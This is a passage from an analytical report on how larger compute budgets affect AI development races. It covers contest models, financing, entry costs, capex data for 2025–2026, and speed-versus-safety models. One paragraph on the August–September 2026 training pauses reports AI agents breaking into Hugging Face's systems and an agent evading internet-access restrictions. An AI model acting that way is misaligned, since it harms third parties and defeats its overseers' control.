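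Total bids are about 2.6 times as large in the last row as in the first, but total costs are only 44 percent higher. When finance is expensive, much of the cost of staying in the race comes from raising the money. A measure of race intensity based only on compute would therefore exaggerate the increase in the total cost of racing.

A company's existing cash still matters when its budget is elastic. Suppose each rival pays the extra finance cost, with k at 0.05, only on money beyond its existing cash. With no cash, each bids 15.6. With cash of 20, each bids 25.6, and with cash of 40, each bids 40. The first 20 of cash raises each bid by only 10 because part of it replaces money the company would have raised anyway. Cash beyond 40 has no effect.

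Suppose finance becomes free for only one of the three rivals, while k stays at 0.05 for the other two and nobody has any cash. The favoured rival raises its bid from 15.6 to 41.9, the other two each cut theirs from 15.6 to 12.2, and total bids rise from 46.8 to 66.2. One developer's success with investors can thus lead its competitors to bid slightly less and still make the race as a whole more intense.

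A larger prize has a different effect from cheaper finance. If k stays at 0.05 and the prize doubles to 360, each bid rises from 15.6 to 23.7. Spending rises by about half but falls from 26 to 20 percent of the prize, because each further unit of money is harder to raise. The race is more intense when measured by money spent, so the falling share does not show that larger budgets weakened the motive to compete.

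### Combining the two changes

One formula covers both the prize gap and the cost of finance. If every rival earns some amount whatever it bids, and they compete for the rest, only the contested amount affects their bids. This amount replaces V in the condition above. The next table shows each rival's bid when there are three rivals. It applies to risk-neutral rivals in a raffle, and to rivals with any attitude to risk if they divide the contested amount in proportion to their bids.

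| k | 180 at stake | 120 at stake | 60 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 15.6 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| 0.005 | 30.6 | 21.9 | 11.9 |
| 0 | 40 | 26.7 | 13.3 |

Bids rise down every column as finance becomes easier, and they never fall, no matter how small the amount at stake. Sharing the prize therefore lowers the level at which bids plateau, but doesn't make them decline as finance becomes easier still.

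Che and Gale found a sudden drop in lobbying spending, but this does not change the answer here. The drop disappears when rivals can exceed the cap at a cost, as companies can when their budgets can grow.

In a very decisive contest, however, moving part of the first prize to the runner-up could increase spending if finance is difficult, provided that the company in last place still earned nothing. Baranski and Goel describe an earlier result by Fang, Noe and Strack for identical rivals in contests that the highest effort always wins. In these contests, more unequal prizes discourage effort when each further unit of effort costs more than the last, and difficult finance makes costs rise in this way.

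### A prize gap that shrinks as companies get richer

Spending can rise and then fall if finance becomes easier while the amount at stake shrinks. In the table, developers who start with expensive finance and 180 at stake each bid 15.6. If finance then improves to a k of 0.005 while the stake falls to 120, each bids 21.9. If money then becomes freely available but the stake falls to 60, each bids 13.3. Developers are better funded at each step, so the final drop comes from the smaller stake.

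This could happen in AI if more compute allowed every developer to build a model that was good enough for most customers. The companies behind the leader would then earn more, and being first would matter less. But the gap in earnings could also widen if extra compute helped the leader turn a small lead into a lasting one and left the others with little. To forecast whether larger budgets will eventually calm the race, we therefore need to know how they affect the earnings of the companies that fall behind.

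### A money prize that rivals seek through effort

Wealth also reduces competition when rivals compete with effort rather than money, even when the prize is divided. If three equal rivals divide the prize, each receives 60 for certain. With logarithmic utility, a rival with wealth w values one more unit of money in proportion to 1/(w + 60). This value falls as w rises, and effort falls in the same proportion.

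If effort at a wealth of 90 is set to 100, effort is 62.5 at a wealth of 180 and 25 at 540. These figures are almost the same as when the winner takes all. Effort falls mainly because money is less valuable to richer people, and only slightly because of the risk.

This exception matters more for researchers' working hours than for compute, which companies buy with money.

### A minimum scale that keeps companies out

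The number of rivals has been fixed so far, but companies can also decide whether to compete at all. Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2019), in *Information disclosure in contests with endogenous entry*, use a model in which each of N entrants in a raffle can expect to gain V/N² after paying for its bid. Three rivals competing for 180 gain 20 each, as in the baseline. Suppose that entering costs F, perhaps because a developer needs some minimum amount of compute before it can train a competitive model. Companies then keep entering until V/N² has fallen to F, which happens when

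N = √(V/F).

The entrants' total bids are (N − 1)V/N, as before. The table gives the results for a prize of 180.

| Cost of entry | Number of rivals | Each rival's bid | Total bids | Total entry costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 25 | 150 | 30 |
| 20 | 3 | 40 | 120 | 60 |
| 45 | 2 | 45 | 90 | 90 |
| 180 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

A higher entry cost reduces total bids, although the two rivals in the third row each bid more than the six in the first. Larger budgets can therefore reduce total bids if they raise the minimum scale of a competitive model and drive companies out. This might happen if the leaders trained ever larger models and customers stopped buying anything smaller.

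Whether such a change makes the race less intense depends on what the entry cost covers. Bids and entry costs add up to 180 in every row. If the entry cost is the price of the smallest useful training run, it is also spending on the race, so total race spending has not fallen. If it covers something else, such as a sales force or legal compliance, less money goes into the race.

Raising the entry cost can reduce total spending, even when the total includes entry costs, because companies enter or leave one at a time. When the entry cost rises from 20 to 21, a third company no longer expects to recover it and stays out. The remaining two bid 45 each and pay 21 each to enter, so the total drops from 180 to 132. The total climbs back to 180 as the entry cost rises to 45. Just above 45, the second company leaves too, and the last one wins without bidding, so it spends only the entry cost.

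If the minimum scale does not grow, larger budgets instead allow companies to enter that previously could not afford to, which increases total bids. An elastic budget makes this more likely, since a lack of cash will not keep out a company that investors expect to make a profit. Only companies that cannot expect to recover the entry cost stay out.

Boosey and his co-authors tested entry decisions in the laboratory. Participants chose between competing and taking a guaranteed payment, which discourages entry in the same way as a fee. Some participants learned how many rivals they had before they bid, and others did not. Fewer people entered when the payment was higher, as the theory predicts, but at the high payment more people entered than the equilibrium predicts.

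When the guaranteed payment was high, revealing the number of entrants strongly increased total bids, mainly because people who knew they faced only a few rivals overbid heavily. Boosey and colleagues explain this by the pleasure of winning and by regret, since an entrant who loses has given up the guaranteed payment for nothing. AI developers usually know who their main rivals are, so if they behave like these participants, a race between a few survivors may remain more intense than the table suggests.

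Sharing the prize can also bring in more competitors. In *Entry into Winner-Take-All and Proportional-Prize Contests*, Cason, Masters and Sheremeta (2010) compared a single-prize tournament with one that divided the same prize in proportion to contestants' achievement. The divided prize attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement because it discouraged weaker contestants less. In their later experiment, where everyone had to compete, dividing the prize reduced effort. A market that several AI companies can share might therefore limit each company's spending but still increase total spending by attracting more companies.

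### Prizes that grow with spending

All of these examples assume that rivals compete for a fixed amount of money. AI research may also increase what there is to win, since better models can do more work for more customers. Suppose the prize starts at V and grows by g for every unit that the rivals spend between them. Writing T for the total of all bids, a rival that bids b can expect to receive

(V + gT) × b/T = V × b/T + gb.

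The rival's share of the growth equals its share of the spending that produced it, so it can expect to get back g for each unit that it bids. The effect is the same as cutting the cost of a unit from 1 to 1 − g. As long as g is below 1, the equilibrium bid is

b = (N − 1)V/(N²(1 − g)).

With three rivals, a starting prize of 180 and g at 0.5, each bids 80 instead of the 40 they would bid for a fixed prize. Total bids double to 240 and the prize grows to 300, so the rivals spend 80 percent of it rather than two thirds. Each still gains only 20 on average, because the prize and total bids both rise by 120. Any lasting benefit goes to customers or chip suppliers.

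A growing prize also makes larger budgets matter over a wider range, because a rival that wants to bid 80 is limited by any budget below 80, not just those below 40. If g reaches 1, each unit that a rival spends pays for itself, and only the cost of finance limits bids. The condition with finance costs then becomes 2kb² = 40, so easier finance intensifies the race without limit. Each rival bids 20 when k is 0.05, 63.2 when k is 0.005 and 200 when k is 0.0005.

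Growth at that rate could not continue forever, because customers have only so much to spend. It may be more realistic to assume that the prize grows with the square root of total spending, so that doubling spending raises the prize by about 41 percent. Three rivals then together spend five sixths of the prize, compared with two thirds when it is fixed, and their bids again level off once money is freely available.

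Spending could also shrink the prize, for example if developers built so much capacity that a price war reduced everyone's revenue. With g at −0.5, each rival bids 26.7, the same as when the losers of the original contest received 60 each. If g falls from positive to negative as the industry expands, spending could rise and then fall even with elastic budgets, and the fall would again come from a change in what developers stood to win.

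## The AI investment boom as a test

AI companies have had more money to spend, and have spent more, each year since 2024. Larger budgets may have intensified the race, but other changes over the same period could also explain the increase in spending, including changes in how much companies expected to gain by winning.

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, applies contest theory directly to this boom. It finds that AI companies invest about 50 percent more than would be efficient. That estimate compares their investment with an ideal level, so it does not show what would happen if their budgets grew and nothing else changed.

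### A race for a few dominant positions

In the model, companies compete for a few dominant positions in the AI market. The prize is "winner-take-most", meaning the companies that reach those positions collect most of the revenue.

Rungcharoenkitkul cites a 1996 model by Clark and Riis in which rivals compete for several prizes through a series of raffles, and each winner drops out before the next draw. The table is a simplified illustration that applies this rule to five rivals competing for 300 in total. Its figures do not come from the BIS paper.

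| Dominant positions | Value of each | Each rival's bid | Total bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 48 | 240 |
| 2 | 150 | 40.5 | 202.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 31.3 | 156.7 |
| 4 | 75 | 19.3 | 96.3 |
| 5 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

If there are two dominant positions instead of one, the rivals still spend about two thirds of the prize. Bids fall to zero only when there are as many positions as rivals.

### Why each company invests too much

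In a contest for a fixed prize, all the bids are wasted for the industry as a whole. Investment in AI also creates something that customers will pay for, so the efficient amount of investment is above zero.

Suppose the industry's revenue is 20 times the square root of its total investment. A single owner would invest 100 and receive 200 in revenue, because beyond that point another unit of investment brings in less than one unit of revenue. Now suppose three companies divide the revenue in proportion to what each invests. When they have invested 100 between them, another unit from one company raises the industry's revenue by 1 but its own revenue by 1.67. The other 0.67 comes from its rivals, and the company ignores their loss when deciding how much to invest. All three therefore keep investing until the total reaches 278.

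Rungcharoenkitkul calls such effects contest externalities and estimates their size from company accounts and disclosed deals. Estimated investment is around 1.5 times the efficient level under what the paper describes as a conservative baseline, and around three times the efficient level where demand is less elastic, meaning that customers buy little more when the price falls. Extra capacity then adds little to the industry's revenue, so more of each company's gain comes from its rivals. In the example, if revenue grew with the fourth root of investment instead of the square root, three companies would invest 4.3 times the efficient amount rather than 2.8 times.

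### Early commitments and circular deals

Companies in the model also rush to invest early because a head start helps them win. Suppose a company can invest 100 now or wait a year to find out whether demand is strong. Strong demand would bring in 240 and weak demand 80, and the two are equally likely. Investing now gains 60 on average, while waiting gains 70, because the company can stay out if demand is weak. A company with no rivals would wait. But if waiting allowed a rival to get ahead and cut the revenue under strong demand to 200, the average gain from waiting would fall to 50, and the company would invest now. If every company reasons this way, each loses 20 when demand is weak.

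Few AI developers could commit so much so early with only their own money. Some borrow. Others use what BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* (2026) calls circular financing, in which a chip maker or cloud company buys shares in an AI developer and the developer promises to buy chips or computing power for several years.

An ordinary investor wants a developer to keep its infrastructure costs down, as *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out, but a cloud company earns money from those costs. Suppose a cloud company invests 10 in a developer that spends all 10 on the company's cloud, and providing the service costs the company 6. The cloud company breaks even if its shares in the developer end up worth 6, whereas an ordinary investor would need them to be worth 10. The cloud company can therefore finance a developer that others would consider too risky. This advantage disappears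 if it could have sold the same capacity to someone else at the same price, which is quite possible while compute is scarce.

Circular deals make a developer's budget elastic, but they also give both companies reason to fear the developer's failure, because the cloud company would lose a customer and the value of its shares in the developer at the same time. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that one company's failure can spread to others through such links, especially when a few companies are at the centre of the network.

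### Why a larger boom ends in a deeper bust

The BIS's annual report uses the same contest model to compare two scenarios. In the first, AI delivers the expected revenue. In the second, its productivity is 50 percent lower and some of the financing is withdrawn. As the companies commit more, the surplus left after investment and debt costs shrinks, and it can become negative if AI is less productive than expected.

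The square-root example gives a similar result when revenue is halved. It leaves out debt.

| Total investment | Surplus if AI delivers | Surplus if AI disappoints |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (efficient) | 100 | 0 |
| 150 | 95 | −28 |
| 278 (three rivals) | 56 | −111 |
| 300 | 46 | −127 |

Investing 150 instead of 100 costs the industry only 5 if AI succeeds, but it turns a break-even result into a loss of 28 if AI disappoints. Healthy profits during the boom are therefore weak evidence against the BIS estimate.

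Debt deepens the bust because AI hardware is specialised and has few potential buyers. Suppose three companies each own chips worth 100 and have debts of 30, 45 and 60. If the chips fall in value to 50, the company that owes 60 cannot repay its lenders and has to sell its chips. That sale might push the value down to 40, and then the company that owes 45 fails too. If each had owed only 30, all three would have survived.

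### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a benefit. The surplus in the BIS's annual report is revenue minus investment and debt service, so it leaves out anything customers gain beyond what they pay. In the square-root example, if those extra gains were worth 22 percent of revenue, investing 150 would be efficient rather than excessive. New technologies often benefit users by much more than that. But harm to people outside the industry would lower the efficient level of investment.

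The number of companies that can succeed also matters. The BIS says only that the race "may be partly driven by the perception" that a few companies will dominate. In the raffle with five rivals, total bids fall by half if there are four good positions instead of two.

The data on deals are also incomplete. The BIS warns that companies rarely disclose the terms of circular deals in detail, and that long data centre leases often contain exit clauses. Some announced commitments may therefore never become spending.

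Over-investment could also be larger than estimated. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes part of cloud companies' investment as defensive, because they fear losing existing customers. Such spending can be sensible for each company without adding any revenue to the industry. The paper also notes that it matters how long the hardware remains useful. To recover its price, a server that costs 60 has to earn 10 a year if it lasts six years, but 20 a year if it is obsolete after three, even before the cost of power and capital.

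Economists also disagree about how much damage a disappointment would do. In Harvard Gazette's *Should U.S. be worried about AI bubble?* (2025), the business professor Andy Wu argues that the largest technology companies seem well insulated. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, conclude that these companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow in line with their spending. The BIS points to the canal, railway and dotcom booms. These all ended badly, so they cannot show how common that outcome is among booms in general.

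### Spending in 2025 and 2026

The five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital expenditure (capex) in 2025, according to Wachter and Wachter, and forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. Capex covers long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that four of the companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Their full-year forecasts also rose between January and October.

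| Company | January forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | October forecast for 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 175–185 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 170 |
| Total | over 640 | 720–740 |

Microsoft's October forecast was $5 billion lower than its July forecast. The company attributed the reduction to late deliveries of capacity from other firms, so the lower forecast does not suggest that Microsoft became less eager to invest.

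Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow the pace of AI. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, an Italian report on the same quarter, cites a Bank of America estimate of up to $1.163 trillion for 2027, which would exceed incoming cash by about $163 billion.

AI developers that rent their compute have also made large plans. Anthropic has data centre commitments of $895.4 billion. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) lists a reported agreement under which OpenAI would buy $300 billion of compute from Oracle over five years. Adding these sums to the cloud companies' capex would count some spending twice, because a chip that Anthropic rents from Amazon appears in both Amazon's investment and Anthropic's compute bill.

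### Cash and debt

Most of the money still comes from the companies' existing businesses. Free cash flow, which is what a company's operations bring in minus its capex, was $62.4 billion for Fitzgerald's four companies over the latest twelve months, so in total their operations still more than covered their capex. But that was down from $209.1 billion a year earlier, and in the third quarter free cash flow was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta.

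They are also borrowing much more. LaC News24 reports that Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $218 billion of investment-grade bonds in the first nine months of 2026. Over the same months, Fitzgerald's four companies, which do not include Oracle, spent more than $515 billion on capex. The bonds could have paid for at most about two fifths of that spending. We can't establish the true share, because a company that borrows to build a data centre can use the cash it saves to buy back its own shares.

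Some borrowing does not appear in these figures. Meta is paying for only 20 percent of data centre projects in Louisiana and Texas that should cost $41 billion, and it will lease the buildings once they are ready. Google has $924 billion of future purchase commitments, more than four times its expected capex for 2026. It has not yet had to pay this money, but it has less freedom to stop spending than its current debt suggests.

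### How much of the spending is a bid

Only part of this spending is aimed at winning the race to more capable AI. In the third quarter, $27.6 billion of Amazon's $78.7 billion in capex was outside its cloud business. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (2026) puts AI infrastructure at about 75 percent of the largest cloud companies' capex, and much of that infrastructure serves customers.

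The amount spent on research depends heavily on how companies divide their compute between research and customers. If three quarters of the four companies' expected 2026 capex goes to AI, they will spend about $550 billion on it. Anthropic used about two thirds of its compute for training, research and internal purposes in the first half of the year. The same share of $550 billion would be about $365 billion. But cloud companies rent much of their capacity to other businesses, so their share is probably lower. A share of one tenth would be $55 billion.

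The companies' accounts do little to narrow this range. Google reports that about 65 percent of its technical investment went into servers and networking equipment and 35 percent into data centres, but the same server can train a model or answer customers' questions. Google's servers also have a useful life of about six years, so a chip it buys for research this year may serve customers later.

The difference between total capex and research compute matters less for the BIS model, because its companies compete for revenue, and capacity that attracts customers helps them win it. But predicting how fast AI capabilities will advance requires the figure for research compute, which could stay the same even if total capex doubled.

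### Why budgets and spending rose together

Even a perfect measure of research spending would not show the effect of larger budgets, because several other changes could have caused the same increase in spending. The table lists the predictions of the simple raffle.

| What changed | Predicted effect on bids | Further evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets had been too small | Rise until budgets no longer limit them | Companies with spare cash barely change their bids |
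| The expected prize grew | Rise | Companies with spare cash also bid more |
| Compute became more expensive | Stay the same in money | Companies buy less compute |
| A fourth rival joined three others | Total rises by an eighth | Each company bids less |
| Customers wanted more AI | Fall, although capex may rise | Companies use more of their compute for customers |

Customer demand grew. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports strong growth in both companies' cloud businesses alongside their higher spending. Amazon told investors that it expects its cloud revenue to grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. Such forecasts would justify more data centres even for a company with no interest in winning a research race.

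According to 劉's *拆解科技巨頭最新財報*, a report from Taiwan, Meta raised its capex forecast in the spring of 2026 mainly because components had become more expensive and it needed more data centres. In the raffle, higher prices don't change spending, but Meta expected to spend more, perhaps because it had already decided how much capacity it needed. Part of the increase therefore went to higher prices rather than additional compute.

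The expected prize is the hardest of these changes to measure because it affects both what companies want to spend and what investors will give them. Spending can also raise budgets. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* describes a cycle in which investment pays for more expensive training runs, whose costs then justify a higher valuation when the developer next raises money. Amazon, at one point Anthropic's largest investor and main infrastructure supplier, used its own assumptions to value its stake in the company.

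In the year to the third quarter of 2025, Fitzgerald's four companies generated $209.1 billion more cash from operations than they spent on capex, so a lack of money was probably not limiting their spending at the time. They then increased quarterly capex by 84 percent, while their free cash flow over twelve months fell by 70 percent. This looks more like a response to a larger prize, higher prices or stronger demand than the effect of a larger budget.

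The argument is not conclusive, since managers may have regarded much of that cash as promised to shareholders. It also applies less well to Anthropic and OpenAI, which have relied on outside investors and could more easily have run into a spending limit. It may soon stop applying to the largest companies too, because if their free cash flow disappears, their spending in 2027 will depend much more on what lenders and shareholders allow.

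### The pauses of August and September 2026

In late summer 2026 the race appeared to slow down. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

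The companies gave safety as the reason for the slowdown. Neither claimed that it had enough money or had lost interest in winning, although a slowdown among rich companies might look roughly like this if wealth weakens the motive to compete. OpenAI's August pause came after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September it paused training again after an agent evaded restrictions on its internet access, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved a planned model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

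Companies do not always reveal their real reasons, and a safety pause can be a convenient excuse for a late product. But the investment data are broadly consistent with the reasons they gave. Capex reached a record in the same quarter as the first pauses, and the small reduction in Microsoft's forecast came from late deliveries. A pause also saves little money when a developer has already committed to pay for its compute. The pauses are better evidence that developers temporarily changed how they used their chips than that they lowered their bids.

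Calls for a slower race are not evidence that the race has become less intense either. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the frontier needed pacing. Rivals in an intense contest have the most to gain from such an agreement, even though none would want to cut its bid alone.

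Money could still have played an indirect part. A developer with plenty of cash can survive a few weeks without training, while one about to run out might feel it has to continue. Larger budgets might then make pauses more likely without making anyone less eager to win. Testing this would require comparing how rich and poor developers respond to similar incidents.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

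The most useful evidence would come from a change in funding that affected some developers but was unrelated to AI's prospects. For example, an investor might lose money in another industry and be unable to pay one developer what it had promised. If that developer cut its research compute while its rivals did not, its budget had probably been limiting it. If it replaced the money at a similar cost and continued as before, its budget had not been much of a limit.

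A fall in a company's share price would be a less useful test. LaC News24 reports that Alphabet's shares lost more than 12 percent in the first trading session after its October results. The fall makes it more expensive for Alphabet to raise money by selling shares, but the price may have fallen because investors now expect AI to earn less. In that case, the expected prize would have changed along with the budget.

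Researchers would also have to account for how rivals react. In the earlier example where finance became free for only one of three rivals, the gap between its bid and each of the others grew by 29.7, but total bids rose by only 19.4. A study that treated the other two as an unaffected comparison group would overstate the effect on total bids by about half.

Testing for a wealth effect requires a different case, in which people became richer but their company could not spend more on the race. Employees selling some of their shares to outside investors is such a case, because the money goes to them, not the company. If research then slowed at these companies compared with similar developers whose employees had not sold, that would support the idea that wealth reduces effort. It would not show that companies with more cash buy less compute.

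For any of these tests, developers would need to report how much compute they use for research and for customers, and what they pay for it. Because there are so few leading developers, a single funding shock would prove little, and researchers would need to study several.

A general bust would not settle whether larger compute budgets intensify or reduce races. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* argues that financing for AI in the West depends on confidence, so investors would provide less money if demand were disappointing. The expected prize and the budgets would then fall together, and their effects would be as hard to separate as during the boom.

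## What more compute does to the balance between speed and safety

Developers can use extra compute for safety research as well as for building more capable systems, so a faster race is not necessarily more dangerous. The danger depends on how they divide the compute between the two and how much the share used for safety research reduces risk.

Formal work on this trade-off goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes the 2016 model as a static race in which developers choose how much safety to sacrifice for speed. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) points out that several later models took each developer's capabilities as given. Those models therefore could not show what happens when developers can afford more compute.

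### A critical number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Each firm divides fixed resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed raises its chance of being first, while putting more into safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. A catastrophe harms every firm, whichever one causes it.

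In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner on average. When there are few firms, extra resources can also make AGI safer because firms put more into safety as well as speed, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the model's authors work. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources make AGI more likely to cause a catastrophe.

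The same number is the dividing line between firms that expect to gain from AGI and firms that race even though they expect to lose from it. Dziuda explains that a firm that stayed out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well race and hope to win.

A simplified example, which does not come from the paper, shows why both changes can happen at the same number. Suppose N firms each have R units of resources and put a share x of them into speed. A firm that put one unit into speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI, and doubling the resources put into speed halves the average wait. The winner's AGI causes a catastrophe with probability x, the share the winner put into speed. Safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, every firm loses 100 in a catastrophe, and firms discount the future at 10 percent a year.

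A firm that chooses a share y while its rivals choose x can expect

[yR(100 − 200y) − 100(N − 1)Rx²] / [1 + yR + (N − 1)xR].

The top line combines what the firm gains or loses from its own success with what it loses from its rivals' catastrophes. The bottom line allows for the time that AGI takes to arrive. The equilibrium condition is

1 − 4x + Rx[(N − 1) − (3N − 1)x] = 0.

With three firms, x = 1/4 solves this equation for any value of R, because 1 − 4x and 2 − 8x are both zero at that point. Three is therefore the critical number of firms in this example.

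| Number of firms | Catastrophe risk, R = 1 | Catastrophe risk, R = 4 | Catastrophe risk, R = 10 | Average wait for AGI, R = 1 | Average wait for AGI, R = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5% | 18.3% | 14.5% | 44.5 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 23.9% | 22.4% | 21.4% | 21.0 years | 2.3 years |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 13.3 years | 1.3 years |
| 5 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 28.2% | 7.5 years | 0.7 years |

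With two firms, each expects to gain when AGI arrives, so each loses by waiting. Firms with few resources face a long wait and put more into speed to shorten it. Better-funded firms face a short wait anyway, so extra safety delays them only a little.

With five firms, each expects to lose when AGI arrives, so each benefits from delay. Poor firms can put off the loss for a long time by holding back. When all the firms are rich, AGI will come soon whatever any one of them does, so each firm gains little by holding back and puts more into trying to win.

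These five firms would all be better off if nobody raced. With resources of 1, each expects to lose 6.9 by racing, but a firm that withdrew while the others raced as before would expect to lose 13.8.

The critical number depends on the stakes. In this example it is 2 + V/D, where V is the value of winning and D is the harm a catastrophe does to each firm. It rises to 4 if the harm is half the value of winning, and falls to 2.5 if the harm is twice that value. Three firms would be too many in the second case, so a government using this result would need to know how developers weigh a catastrophe against winning.

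The example also assumes that danger depends only on how a firm divides its resources between speed and safety. If each additional unit of safety work instead halved the danger, more resources would make AGI safer in a wider range of cases, because a firm could do more safety work without slowing down.

### When greater capability makes safety harder

Jensen and colleagues describe more explicitly what compute can buy. In their model each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Performance determines its chance of winning a Tullock contest, and safety determines its odds of avoiding a disaster. With X_p units of compute for performance and X_s for safety, the model sets

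performance = B × X_p^β

safety = A × X_s^α / performance^θ.

Here α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. A safety level of 9 means odds of 9 to 1 against causing a disaster, or a 90 percent chance of avoiding one.

When two developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster less likely if θ is below α/β and more likely if θ is above it. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so quadrupling the compute used for safety or performance doubles the result. If a developer quadruples both, the extra safety compute doubles its odds of avoiding a disaster, but its doubled performance divides those odds by 2^θ. If the odds start at 9 to 1, a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster, they rise to about 12.7 to 1, or 93 percent, when θ is 0.5. They fall to 4.5 to 1, or 82 percent, when θ is 2.

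The threshold stayed the same when Jensen and colleagues also let developers change how they divide their compute. They solved the model numerically for many combinations of values rather than proving the result, and they describe their findings as robust observations about the model.

This threshold does not depend on the number of firms, so cheaper compute makes even two developers more dangerous if safety gets hard enough to achieve as performance improves. The paper cites a 2022 study in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew, which would suggest that safety can keep up with performance. But harmlessness in conversation is a poor guide to whether people could control a system more capable than they are.

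### How much of the danger comes from the contest

In Gan's racing scenario, three labs compete during a takeoff, the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every domain. Each lab chooses to put 50 percent of its compute into capability research, with safety fixed at 5 percent and the rest going to customers. The takeoff lasts 18 months, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, the labs would put 0.06 percent into research, the takeoff would last 69 months, and the probability of catastrophe would be 6 percent.

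Slowing down gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before the most dangerous systems arrive, but it also means the labs spend longer with systems that are already dangerous. Gan measures the net benefit of one more month of delay by how much it reduces the cumulative hazard, where a hazard of 0.01 corresponds to about a 1 percent chance of catastrophe.

Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.0025, enough to offset receiving the payoff later. A racing lab accepts the delay only if the reduction is at least about 0.083. Of the difference, 0.005 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, and 0.075 because a lab that slows down is less likely to win the prize.

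Removing the contest from the model lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. But if the labs first take full account of the danger they add, the probability falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest then closes only 39 percent of the original gap. The order matters because ignoring two thirds of the danger also makes each lab respond more strongly to the prize. Gan averages the two results and attributes 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

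If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, competition for the prize accounts for an average of 44 percent of the gap. The remaining 56 percent comes from labs ignoring the danger they pose to others, so ending the competition would leave much of the problem in place.

The 18 months and the 75 percent are illustrative, like the strength of the contest, and come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumes that half of the industry's value at the end of the takeoff goes to the winner of the contest. For example, each lab might keep 100 whatever happens, and the winner might get another 300. A smaller prize gap can reduce danger as well as spending. If the winner's extra prize were only 100, the labs would cut their research share to about 8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 49 percent.

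### Whether more compute changes Gan's result

Compute doubles every six months in Gan's model, regardless of what the labs do. When Gan changed the doubling time to 20 months, removing the contest first closed 89 percent of the gap instead of 91. But Gan also readjusted the model so that racing labs still put half their compute into research and faced the same danger. The test therefore shows that the contest remains important when compute grows more slowly, but not whether slower growth would make the race safer.

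The paper's equations imply that doubling each of the three labs' compute throughout the takeoff would leave its length at 18 months and the probability of catastrophe at 75 percent, although the paper does not discuss this case. Capability research depends on how many chips a lab uses for it, while safety learning depends on the share of compute that goes to safety and on the time that passes. The labs would therefore cut the share of compute they spend on capability research from 50 to 25 percent, which keeps the number of chips the same, and shift all the compute withdrawn from research to customers.

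The case with three labs resembles the baseline contest, in which a larger budget does not change bids. The labs already have enough compute to go faster but hold back because they fear a catastrophe. Four labs race harder and put 95 percent of their compute into capability research, the most the model allows. If they had more compute, they would use at least some of it to go faster, and the danger would rise.

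The answer for three labs depends on the assumption that a lab with twice as many chips learns no more about safety if it devotes the same share of them to safety research. If safety research did benefit from the extra chips, more compute could make the takeoff safer, though the labs would lose part of that benefit by speeding up. When Gan makes safety research 25 percent more productive, racing labs raise their research share from 50 to 61 percent, so the probability of catastrophe falls to 66 percent instead of the 63 percent it would reach at the original speed.

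### Whether safety can keep pace

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can adjust their speed during a race while safety advances at a fixed rate. Both firms risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of safety. Development costs nothing in the model, so budgets have no direct effect, but extra compute could raise the firms' top speed, the pace of safety, or both.

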